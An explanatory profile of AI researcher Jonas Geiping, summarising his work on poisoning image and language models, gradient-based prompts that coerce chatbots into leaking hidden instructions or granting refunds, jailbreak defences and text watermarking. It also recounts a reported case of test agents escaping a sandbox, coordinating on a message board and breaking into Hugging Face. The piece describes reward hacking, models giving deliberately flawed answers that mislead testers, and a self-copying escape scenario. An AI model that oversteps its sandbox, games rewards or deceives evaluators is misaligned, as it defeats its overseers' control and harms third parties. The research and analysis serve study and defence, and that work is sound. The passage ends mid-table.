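# Jonas Geiping on data poisoning, coercing language models, watermarking and latent reasoning

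## Who is Jonas Geiping, and what does he say about AI safety?

Jonas Geiping is a machine learning researcher in Tübingen, Germany. The group he leads at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems studies how people can manipulate AI models, whether technical fixes can make the models safer, and how to build capable models with less computing power. He is best known for work on poisoned training data, prompts that coerce language models, watermarks for machine-written text, and models that reason without writing their reasoning down. Nearly all of this research is joint work. In 2026 German journalists also asked him to explain what was going wrong in AI companies' own test environments.

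Geiping has a background in applied mathematics and a doctorate in computer science, according to *Dr. Jonas Geiping*, a profile by the regional AI research network Cyber Valley. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen describes his background more specifically as mathematical optimisation, the study of how to find the best values for many numbers at once. Before Tübingen he spent time at the universities of Münster, Siegen and Maryland, according to *Jonas Geiping*, a guest profile from the podcast TWIML AI. His optimisation background matters because much of his work treats an attack as a search for the input, or the piece of training data, that makes a model fail.

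His group officially works on "safety- and efficiency-aligned learning". Its description, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Safety- and Efficiency- aligned Learning*, gives its central question as "Can we ever make these models “safe”, and how do we define this?" The definition matters because without one, nobody can tell whether a defence has worked or has only stopped the attacks its designers thought of. The group also asks how changes that make models cheaper or more capable affect their safety.

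### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine what it predicts. To train it, developers feed it text, measure how far its predictions miss, and compute the gradient: the direction and size of the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the error. Training then steps the other way:

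new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Alignment means training a model to act as its developers and users intend. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary text, before they answer. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps.

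Geiping's "Inverting Gradients" concerns federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in gradients instead of their private data. Geiping and colleagues recovered private images from those gradients by searching for an image that would have produced the same update. The goldfish loss, another joint project, reduces memorisation by leaving some tokens out of the error calculation, so that training never covers a complete passage and the model is less able to recite it. Geiping's personal website, *Jonas Geiping*, lists work on efficiency that includes "Cramming" (2023), an attempt to train a language model on one graphics processor in one day.

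### What alignment can promise

Geiping set out much of his position on 25 August 2026, at a press briefing with two other German researchers: Kristian Kersting, who works on machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI at the University of Hamburg. The record is Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), an unedited, machine-generated German transcript. It attributes some remarks to the wrong speaker, so it is better suited to paraphrasing his views than to quoting him word for word.

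Geiping said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic combine several protections. Classifiers sort users' requests and the model's answers into dangerous and harmless, and monitors check the chain of thought for signs of what the model is trying to do. These protections control the model from outside, whereas alignment is the attempt to get the right behaviour from the model itself. If a user tells an agent to solve a task without going on the internet, an aligned agent follows the instruction as the user meant it, while a poorly aligned one may find and use a way online that nobody has technically blocked. Geiping added that there is no single alignment, because people hold many different values that a model could be aligned to.

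Lauscher reported that, in her group's research, filters in the outside layers make disproportionately many errors on text that mentions certain identities or cultures, and on certain languages. A system that blocks too much may be very safe but of little use to those groups.

Geiping contrasted alignment with the science-fiction idea of a robot that obeys three laws exactly. Developers train a model on many examples of how to behave in different situations, then hope the behaviour carries over to new ones. Alignment is therefore an empirical matter, and the training doesn't guarantee that a model will always follow a given rule. When a journalist asked whether one could write values into a model in machine-readable form, he answered that this misunderstands how neural networks work.

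Kersting objected. His field, neurosymbolic AI, combines neural networks with explicit rules. He cited a system that checks training images against a written policy, as well as methods that turn a network's internal activity up or down according to logical knowledge. Lauscher agreed that such steering is possible to a degree, but called the methods brittle. She said they work on the scenarios researchers test and sometimes have side effects, and mentioned the finding that training a model on insecure code can make it behave in a racist way. On present evidence Geiping has the stronger argument, at least as a description of what companies do, and Kersting conceded that he might. But Kersting still maintains that the weakness of today's methods doesn't prove better ones are impossible.

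Researchers are trying to build models without dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, Geiping said, but it is hard to separate knowledge of chemical agents from the basic biology that medicine needs. A model with internet access can also look up what its training left out.

### The trouble with rewarding solutions

Of the changes in training, the growth of reinforcement learning over the previous two years concerns Geiping most. Rewarding a model for solving tasks makes it a very good problem solver, but sometimes the training pushes it harder to find a solution than to consider what it is allowed to do. He described logs from the British government's AI safety institute in which a model's reasoning went back and forth: this was probably a simulation, so the action was allowed; it looked like the real internet, so perhaps the action was not allowed; but there were points to earn, so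 the model should go ahead.

OpenAI found the same mechanism when it reviewed its own training runs. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs, and it discovered a flaw that let it write files to where the library was stored. It copied the original, submitted the copy, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

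Geiping's reason for not abandoning reinforcement learning was that the ability to solve problems is general. Training that teaches a model to get around obstacles in mathematics also teaches it to get around obstacles its developers put there on purpose. The same training took models from being unable to do mathematics to a good university level in two years. OpenAI makes the related point that users often want a model to find a hidden shortcut, so it is difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

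This argument has limits. OpenAI also measured how often a model would attack computer infrastructure outside its task, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The model still had the skill, but whether it used it depended heavily on the set-up. In *KI und Kontrollverlust*, an interview for the technology site ComputerBase on 16 September 2026, Andreas Frischholz summarised Geiping as saying that developers can reduce the tendency to cheat, but that a model that shows no misbehaviour on one benchmark is like a program with one bug fixed, because the result tells you little about other areas.

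### The Hugging Face break-in

Much of the August briefing was about an incident the month before. The main source on it is OpenAI's technical report. The company was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access, but could fetch software packages through an internal store, Artifactory. In May, during training, agents had begun leaving notes for one another in that store. On 8 July agents exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet, and they looked for solutions to their test tasks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They used further flaws and login credentials that people had left exposed online to break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the break-in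 the next day.

Geiping's diagnosis was that the episode took OpenAI by surprise and that the company had therefore done little monitoring. It could have had software read the agents' chains of thought or track their actions. With perhaps millions of agents running internally, that costs money, but he saw nothing in the incident that better monitoring and better systems could not solve. (Monitoring of this kind needs a model that writes its reasoning down, which sits awkwardly with his own research on models that do not.)

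OpenAI's account largely supports his view. The company had mainly monitored chains of thought in internal coding work, and much less in research runs. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. More monitoring would have helped, but people had already seen important parts of the problem and underestimated them. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Staff traced it to the test and to the agents' improvised message board, and the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the store, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They blocked the routes they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

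His remarks on test environments need a similar correction. He said OpenAI had perhaps bought a cheaper sandbox than it should have, because half a year earlier nobody thought a model could break one. He also said that in an emergency one can simply pull the plug and test systems offline. But these agents already had no direct internet connection, and they got out through a shared service that did have one, so pulling the plug works only if it disconnects everything the agents can reach.

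Geiping's most reassuring claim was that the break-in may technically have been a crime but caused no damage, and that the same was true of every case in the previous two months. He concluded that the world was doing relatively well on safety. Given the details in OpenAI's report, his claim is hard to accept unless damage is defined narrowly. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took production credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent used a forged access token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, and others reposted some private data in public repositories. Both companies had to clean up afterwards. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, and nobody has described destruction on the scale of an ordinary criminal attack. That is a narrower claim than "no damage", though Geiping may not have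 known all these details at the time.

In September, Frischholz wrote that news of several other intrusions by agents, going back to the spring, had gradually come out since the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic and Meta had also reported incidents. Because cases were still coming to light, the absence of known damage in August was weak evidence that no damage had occurred.

### Do models have motives, and does capability make them riskier?

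In the same briefing, Geiping said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to read test tasks, because they were motivated to solve them. Kersting interrupted him to say that models have no motivation, since the word implies self-interest and some kind of self-awareness, and nobody has shown that models have either. He also complained that a company had turned down the safety measures and told the models to try to get out, and then everyone marvelled when they did. If a car in a crash test went through the wall and hit a spectator, he said, people would ask about the safety precautions rather than admire the car's capabilities.

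Geiping replied that "motivation" might be the wrong term, but that a functional description is enough. The agent had a task, and internet access and another company's data were instrumental goals, steps that served the task. That description holds whether or not the agent experiences anything. He regarded the rest as a question of semantics.

He seems right for the purposes of safety. Someone who expects an agent to look for answers wherever they might be will predict this incident better than someone who thinks of the model as a passive tool, and neither view requires a theory of consciousness. Kersting's complaint about the set-up is also partly right, because OpenAI ran the test without the filters it uses in public products. But by OpenAI's account, the task was to build working attacks on the test programs, and the model was not meant to leave the sandbox. The crash-test comparison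 also omits that an agent, unlike a car, keeps trying different approaches.

Geiping's disagreement with Lauscher was quieter and more important for policy. She argued that greater capability alone does not make models riskier, because risk depends on how a model is used. A few years ago, she said, nobody would have given a language model internet access and thousands of tools, or asked it to hack anything. Geiping insisted that capability did play a part in the incidents. He said that models from six months earlier could work for only a few hours at a time and could not have done the same thing on the same tasks, whereas the new ones could keep searching for weaknesses for days or weeks.

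OpenAI's figures partly support both Geiping and Lauscher. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, which fits Geiping's view. But no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Tasks that may have been impossible, long running times and reduced safeguards were all choices about the set-up, as Lauscher would expect. The models were capable of the break-in, and the set-up made it likely. In practice, a set-up that was safe with last year's model may not be safe with this year's, even if nobody changes anything else, as happened with OpenAI's sandbox.

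Geiping sees losing control of a model altogether as a further step. In his example, a model with access to the internet and to the server it runs on copies itself to a rented machine, and its developers no longer know where it is. In August he called this hypothetical because nobody had yet lost a model, but he thought it would be a question for the following year. By September, in Frischholz's summary, he was also saying that it is an effective safeguard that the leading models run mainly on the servers of large cloud companies, because those companies are a central point of control. It is unclear what happens with stronger models, or with models that anyone can download.

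### Limited release, open models and who pays for security

In an earlier briefing on 13 May 2026, transcribed in Science Media Center's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026), Geiping had discussed how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind. Anthropic and OpenAI had just restricted access to versions of their newest models because the models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Geiping thought a limited release was a good step, since companies usually learn to block a kind of attack only after they have seen it. A period with selected partners lets them see more of what a model can do, and repair some of the software it can break, before everyone has it. He did not think secrecy would last by itself, since a leak is always possible and competing companies may be tempted to release quickly and broadly.

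Geiping and Thorsten Holz, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, differed on how much time a limited release gives before open models catch up. Holz had just tested models on about 900 tasks that required a working attack on a flawed program. Anthropic's restricted model solved around 160 and OpenAI's around 120. Among the open-weight models he tried, only the Chinese model GLM solved any. Holz expected open models to catch up in six months to a year. Geiping thought four to six months more likely, because a newer Chinese model, Kimi 2.6, was already much better than GLM in some of his own group's tests. He also cautioned against relying on any such estimate, because a model may already be capable of an attack that nobody has made it carry out for lack of the right surrounding software, and one clever tool could suddenly close the gap.

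If he is right about the gap between restricted and downloadable models, keeping models on central servers gives only temporary protection at any given level of capability. A downloadable model may be able to do by autumn what a restricted model can do in May, and people can run it without a cloud company's approval.

Geiping said one can only tell whether the alarm about these models was marketing after many outsiders have used them. In this case, the maintainers of Firefox, the video software FFmpeg and the download tool cURL, who had no product to sell, had already confirmed that the flaws were real. He did think companies liked to overcount the flaws.

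In May, he worried more about the economic effects. If the most expensive model finds flaws that cheaper ones miss, every software maker may have to run it on its own code for months before attackers get access to the same model. Security would then depend on who can pay for more computation, and a website may be unsafe simply because an AI built it cheaply. Small German firms might be unable to produce secure software and have to buy it from Microsoft or Amazon. Geiping called that a loss and wondered whether Germany could protect or strengthen its own software industry, but neither he nor the others had a worked-out proposal.

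Konrad Rieck, who studies machine learning and security at the Technical University of Berlin, was less gloomy. He pointed out that secure software has always cost more than insecure software, and that companies can use open-weight models to find their own bugs just as attackers can. The flaws already exist, and each repair leaves one fewer. He expected a difficult period followed by safer systems. Rieck's argument is strong for well-known software with active maintainers, but weaker for the small firms Geiping had in mind, which, as Holz noted, may lack both the money and the expertise to use the tools.

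### Regulation in the background

Geiping has said comparatively little about regulation. Asked in August about the balance between rules and free experimentation, he said the question mattered more in the United States, where companies build the strongest systems, than in Germany, which has no very capable ones. He did want a balance, and his model was aviation, where passengers hardly notice the great deal of safety work involved. He thought AI should get to the same point, with the right precautions for each use running in the background.

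Aviation became safer through outside inspectors, compulsory reporting and public investigations of accidents. AI has much less of this, which limits the comparison. Lauscher observed at the briefing that what the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in came from the company responsible, and she asked for more independent tests. Kersting, otherwise the most impatient of the three with talk of risk, wanted Germany to found its own AI safety institute on the British example. OpenAI chose to bring in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its agents' behaviour, whereas an airline has to accept an outside investigation after a crash.

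## How can training data or prompts be used to manipulate a model?

Unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents had no outside attacker behind them, most of Geiping's work on attacks concerns someone who wants a model to fail. That person can tamper with the data before training (data poisoning) or manipulate the model afterwards through the text it reads. The main poisoning papers here are from 2020 and 2021 and deal with image classifiers. The papers on prompts start in 2023, once there were chatbots to attack.

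### Poisoned images

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) sets out what an attacker knows, can change and wants, using the example of a system that sorts images of luggage into safe and dangerous. The attacker wants the system to pass one particular bag. They can't change the system or its image of the bag, but they can change a few of the images it trains on. People check those images, so each one has to look normal and keep its correct label. After training, the system does well on every ordinary test but wrongly passes that one bag.

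The attacker may alter a small share of the training images, usually under 1 per cent, and shift each pixel value by at most a fixed amount, such as 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. They know what type of network the victim will train, but not its random starting weights, the order of the training images, or the random crops and flips applied to them. The victim trains the whole network from scratch, which defeated most earlier attacks.

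Working out exactly which pixels to change is difficult because they affect the final prediction only through the training run. The attacker would have to trace their effect through every training step. MetaPoison, an earlier method from an overlapping team, traced a few steps at a time across 24 models, which took as much computation as about 8,900 passes through the training data.

Gradient matching is a shortcut. If the attacker could add the image of the bag to the training set with the label "safe", training would do the rest, because the gradient from that image would move the weights towards the wrong answer. The threat model rules this out. But the attacker can adjust other, correctly labelled images until their gradients point the same way. Write g for the gradient that would cause the wanted error and p for the summed gradient of the poisoned images. The attack then minimises

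loss = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In a model with only two weights, g might be (3, 4). If p is (4, 3), the product g · p is 12 + 12 = 24 and both gradients have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. If p is (4, −3), the product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the loss is 1. A training step of size 0.01 on the first set of poisons brings the model closer to the wrong answer, lowering the attacker's error by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. The same step on the second set leaves the error roughly unchanged. The loss is designed not to depend on the length of p, because gradient lengths vary enormously over a training run and the attacker can only hope to control the direction.

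Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, ordinary training will keep reducing the attacker's error until it levels off. But the attack enforces alignment at only one set of weights, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it works in practice. In experiments, the measured alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it turned negative after an early phase.

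They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. ResNet-18 and VGG11 are types of image network. Google's Cloud AutoML is a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing what kind of model it is.

| Data and victim | Share poisoned | Pixel limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 16 | 90% success |
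| CIFAR-10 benchmark, ResNet-18 | 1% | 8 | 45% success |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, VGG11 | 1% | 8 | 8% success |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 8 | 80% success |
| ImageNet, Cloud AutoML | 0.1% | 32 | Wrong label ranked first in 1 of 5 runs, in the top five in all 5 |

The ImageNet poisons took less than four hours to make on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. The VGG11 figure is low because the attacker prepared the poisons on a ResNet-18. It rose to 35 per cent when the attacker prepared them on a mix of six networks, so the attack depends a good deal on guessing the victim's network. Random crops and flips cut success on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 32.5 per cent, but it recovered to about 91 per cent when the attacker applied the same crops and flips while making the poisons.

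The AutoML test is weaker than it may look. Everywhere else, *Witches' Brew* counts an attack as successful only if the wrong label ranks first. By that standard, the attack succeeded in one of five runs, on a single target image and with the loosest pixel limit. The phrase "industrial scale" in the subtitle is fair for the size of the dataset, but less so for an attack on an unknown commercial system. A real bag would also look slightly different in every image, while these experiments target one fixed picture.

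### Training on home-made poison

Existing defences worked poorly. Filters that look for unusual training images did little better than guessing, because these poisons are spread among the clean images rather than clustered apart. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example, reduced the attack's success rate to below 15 per cent only by lowering accuracy by more than 20 points.

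*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) defends a model by training it on poisons the defender makes. At each training step, the defence splits the current batch of images in two. It treats one part as stand-in targets, gives them a false label, and runs a short poisoning attack on the other part. It then trains the model on the whole altered batch with the correct labels, to make it less sensitive to poison. The defender has an advantage over a real attacker because they can attack the model they are training, while the attacker has to use a substitute. Five rounds of pixel changes per batch were enough, compared with 250 in the original attack.

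On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90 per cent to zero in 20 trials, even when the attacker knew about the defence and trained a substitute model in the same way. Accuracy fell from 92.01 to 88.32 per cent, and training time rose from 16 minutes to more than four hours. A sixteenfold increase is tolerable for a small image model but would be out of the question for a large language model, which partly explains why this line of defence has remained limited to images.

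The new defence wasn't always the best choice for images either. When the victim retrained only the last layer, two simple filters stopped a different attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy, while the new defence still let 10 per cent through. Geiping and colleagues point out that this setting suits filters. Against backdoors, where a small patch on an image triggers the error, an elaborate search for the worst possible patch took six hours and had no effect on an attack that used a Firefox logo. Pasting in random patches from other training images cut the same attack's success rate from about 80 to 26 per cent without adding training time.

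### Poisoning a language model

Language models train on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows. People used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made attacks on large models seem impractical, because an attacker could not plausibly write even 0.1 per cent of a large model's training text.

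Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the bigger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models had read over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents are 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

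Gibberish is easy to teach a model but of little use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern, though, when they fine-tuned finished chat models, training them further on a smaller dataset. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The main uncertainty is how long a backdoor lasts. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The rate depended on how the poison had been added, but the team had too few cases to say why. Companies train their models a great deal after the web-text stage, so a backdoor that works at the end of that stage may no longer work when the model is released.

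Adding clean data can also make a model pick up a hidden behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists made for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

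Their explanation is a small regression model:

trait = a × task + b × trigger

Here the trait is speaking German, the task is writing number lists and the trigger is Michael's name. In the poisoned data, the task and trigger always occur together, so the data determine only the sum of a and b, and training tends to link the German to the task. This link has no visible effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean lists show the task without the trigger or the trait. They force a towards zero, so training links the German to the name instead.

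The controls support this. More training on the same poisoned data made no difference, twenty times as much poisoned data without clean data gave at most 4 per cent German, and removing Michael's name from the poisoned lists eliminated the effect. The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though more weakly. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at a test, under an instruction that explicitly asked it to cheat. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

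The two papers are more compatible than they seem. Souly's team found that clean data made little difference, while Clarke's found that it created the backdoor. But the fine-tuning data in Souly's study already contained the contrast between equal numbers of harmful questions with and without the trigger, with refusals following those without it. Clarke's result is more awkward for anyone checking training data, because a batch can pass a test on its own and still plant a backdoor once somebody mixes it with harmless material. So far the evidence comes from small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison.

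### What a prompt can make a model do

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its training should make it refuse. By early 2024, jailbreaking was the main goal of research on adversarial attacks on chatbots. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, argued that this focus was too narrow. A rude reply from a chatbot that only produces text does limited harm. Once a chatbot can send emails or issue refunds, the question is whether a user can make it do anything it is technically able to do.

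Geiping's team used a program to write the attacks. It uses the model's gradient to estimate which changes to a string of tokens would make the desired output more likely, tests several hundred, keeps the best and repeats. This requires access to the model's weights. The main target was the smallest chat model in Meta's LLaMA-2 family, which takes little compute to attack and which Meta had trained heavily for safety. For most goals, the team sampled 50 answers per attack and measured how much of the desired output appeared. Some attacks also had to work in conversations that hadn't been used to create them.

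The results covered quite different kinds of harm:

- Data extraction: one attack made the model repeat its hidden instructions with about 90 per cent success, although those instructions told it never to reveal them. The instructions in the test were new to the attack.
- Misdirection: a car dealer's chatbot, told repeatedly never to give refunds, offered one every time. In another case, text that is gibberish to a Chinese reader made the model return a web link of the attacker's choosing when a user asked for a translation.
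- Denial of service: answers grew from an average of 128 tokens to about 6,000, which would run up the operator's computing bill.
- Control: a short string ended the conversation at once, whatever came before it. The team noted that something similar might one day stop an agent that had got out of control.

Some attempts failed even when the program met its objective. For example, when the objective was to make the model avoid a list of standard refusal phrases, the model went on refusing in mock-Shakespearean English.

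### Why these prompts work

The attacks look like noise but have recurring elements, most often computer code. Models learn from web pages that mix code with ordinary language, and a program's output is whatever the code specifies, polite or not. Many attacks seem to get the model to continue a piece of code instead of holding a conversation. Others blur the line between what the user wrote and what the model wrote, or switch language halfway through.

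The program also found glitch tokens, which can set off strange behaviour because the model has learned little about them. A model's vocabulary is fixed before its main training, often from a different sample of text, and some tokens from that sample hardly ever occur in the main training text. Geiping and colleagues consider this an oversight that developers could fix by checking the vocabulary. The code problem is harder to fix because people want one model that can both talk and program.

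When the team banned code-like tokens, attacks on the hidden instructions became less effective but still worked. According to the paper, code therefore makes attacks easier but isn't essential. The list covers only what one search program found in a few models, and a different program might find something else.

The team concludes more broadly that developers should treat any output that depends on user input as insecure, and adds, "Fundamentally, there might be no fix for this." A theorem by other researchers gives this some support. It shows that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, a long enough prompt will bring that behaviour out. But the prompt may need to be impractically long. In the team's tests, longer target outputs needed longer attacks, and the attack length may grow faster than the output length. Attacks also succeeded less often on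 several other models. The refund attack, for instance, worked 41 per cent of the time on the largest LLaMA-2 chat model. The experiments show that a determined attacker with the weights could make these models do many things they shouldn't, but the team did not test how often an outsider could do this to a commercial system.

The paper also suggested that language models might be further from use as autonomous agents than people thought if companies had to solve this problem first, but companies went ahead without solving it.

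### Filters, paraphrasing and more training

A few months earlier, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, including Geiping, 2023) tested three older defenses from image security against automatically generated jailbreaks.

The simplest defence is a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives each one in ten thousand, it is 10,000. Gibberish scores very high, and the filter caught practically every attack. Attackers who knew about the filter could search for prompts that both worked and read smoothly, but they struggled to find them with the search programs of 2023. The filter also blocked between 6 and 9 per cent of harmless requests. That is too many for a filter that rejects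 prompts outright, but it could still flag prompts for a second look.

In paraphrasing, another model rewrites the request first, which usually destroys the odd string but keeps the meaning. On the chat model Vicuna, this cut the attack success rate from 79 to 5 per cent, the same as with no attack. It barely helped on Alpaca, but Alpaca complied with 95 per cent of harmful requests anyway, so there was little safety training to protect. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of normal answers by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. Jain and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who has the rewriting model's weights can get it to reproduce the attack string.

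Adversarial training was disappointing. It is the standard defence for image classifiers, where an attack takes only a handful of computations, but a single attack on a language model could take hours. The team therefore trained on harmful requests written by people. Machine-written attacks still succeeded 95 to 96 per cent of the time, and the model became slightly worse at ordinary tasks. A harsher version of the training made the model repeat the same token over and over.

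The more lasting idea from Jain's team was a threat model that limits the attacker's computing budget and assumes that important parts of the defence stay secret. Image researchers limit how much an attacker may alter the input, which makes little sense for text because nobody inspects a chatbot's input for tiny changes. Under the team's threat model, a defence is worthwhile even if it only makes attacks require much more computation, but the good results are provisional because a better search program could undo them.

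Geiping's group in Tübingen has continued in this direction, looking for threat models that allow fair comparisons between attacks and reflect what a real attacker could do. It has also studied attacks in which one language model writes the prompts used against another. These tend to succeed when the attacking model is more capable than the target, and to fail more often as the target becomes more capable than the attacker. If this pattern holds, testing a new model with an older attacking model will make the new model look safer than it is.

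The group's paper "Strategic Dishonesty" describes a problem with how jailbreaks are scored. Some models respond to a harmful request with an answer that sounds harmful but contains errors that make it useless. An automatic grader that reads only the answer counts this as a successful jailbreak, so the test overstates the danger. But it is also concerning that a model can mislead the people testing it, and that a grader would need expert knowledge to notice.

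### How often does it happen?

At a May 2026 cybersecurity briefing recorded by Science Media Center, Geiping described companies' mix of filters and safety training as layered but reactive. Older models would help with a break-in if the user called it a security exercise, but this no longer works on the better ones. An attacker can still split a job into harmless-looking pieces across separate conversations, which makes it hard for a model to refuse because only the attacker sees the whole.

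OpenAI's repairs shortly before the Hugging Face break-in were reactive in the same way, even though no user was attacking anything.

Geiping was less worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page for a model to follow. His example, from the 2024 paper, was an email that makes an assistant forward its owner's messages and then delete the evidence. He said there had been few such attacks in practice because it is hard to make them reliable enough to profit from. He expected the incentive to attack to grow as companies let models deal with customers and make decisions on their own.

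This is more cautious than "almost anything", but the two claims are compatible. The 2024 attacks relied on access to the target's weights and as many attempts as needed, and someone emailing a commercial assistant has neither. The argument from reliability is less convincing when attempts cost little. Fraudulent emails are profitable although most people ignore them, and Rieck reported at the same briefing that personalising such emails with AI had nearly tripled the share of people who clicked. An injection that works once in a thousand emails could be worth sending if the emails cost nothing to send.

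The Hugging Face case is inconclusive because no outsider had planted instructions for the agents. But they did take part in a message board that other agents had improvised, and prompt injection depends on the same tendency to act on text from unchecked sources.

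## How does a text watermark work, and does it survive editing?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a computer can test for. Geiping and his colleagues at the University of Maryland published their method in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. They worried about spam, fake news sites, cheating at school, and the web filling up with machine-written text that later models would train on.

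### Green tokens

To write a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, add three steps just before the pick:

1. A hash function turns the preceding token into a number, the seed. The same token always gives the same seed.
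2. A random number generator uses the seed to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. A share γ of all tokens, for example a quarter, goes on the green list.
3. The program adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token.

Each new token produces a new split, so a word that is green in one place can be red in another, and readers have no fixed set of favoured words to spot. The bonus multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" is green, its chance rises from 50 to 88 per cent.

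The detector doesn't need the model. It only needs the text and the rule for making the lists, so it can recreate the green list at every position and count how many tokens are green. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will hit a green token about γ of the time. With G green tokens among T, the test is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

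With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 90, z is about 6.5. If editing reduces the count to 70, z falls to about 3.3. But the edited text is still 35 per cent green, and 800 tokens at that rate would contain 280 green ones, compared with 200 expected by chance, so z would again be about 6.5.

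Kirchenbauer's team mostly uses a threshold of z > 4, which human text should exceed about three times in 100,000. The unedited text in the example scores well above it, and the short edited text scores below it. The calculation assumes that each token is an independent draw. An article that keeps repeating "Barack Obama" would score too high if "Obama" is green after "Barack", so the detector should count a repeated pair only once.

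### Why predictable text carries little signal

The team's simplest version banned red tokens. This made the watermark very easy to detect, but the model sometimes couldn't write "Obama" after "Barack". If green tokens get a bonus instead, the model still almost always picks a token it is nearly sure of, even a red one. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9 per cent and is red while every alternative is green, a bonus of 2 raises the combined chance of the alternatives from 0.1 to only 0.7 per cent. This preserves the quality of the text, but predictable passages carry almost no watermark.

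Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a lower limit on the expected number of green tokens. Writing α for e^δ, it is

expected green tokens ≥ T × S × γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

S is the "spike entropy", which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens. It is the average over the text of Σ p / (1 + cp), where p is each token's probability and c is a constant that depends on γ and δ. S is close to 1 when many tokens are about equally likely. When the model is always certain of the next token, S is so low that the limit falls to γT, the value expected by chance.

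In tests with a small open-weight model, γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the formula predicted at least 142 green tokens in 200. The measured average was 159.5, above the detection threshold of about 128. The detector caught 98.4 per cent of the watermarked texts. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as a sports report in a rigid format or a news article the model had memorised and reproduced almost word for word.

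A bigger bonus makes the watermark stronger but pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise have chosen. The table shows the team's detection rates for texts of about 200 tokens with γ = 0.25. The last column gives an upper bound, from another of the team's proofs, on how much the watermark can increase the average surprise of a token, measured with the unwatermarked model.

| Bonus δ | Watermarked texts detected at z > 4 | Upper limit on surprise |
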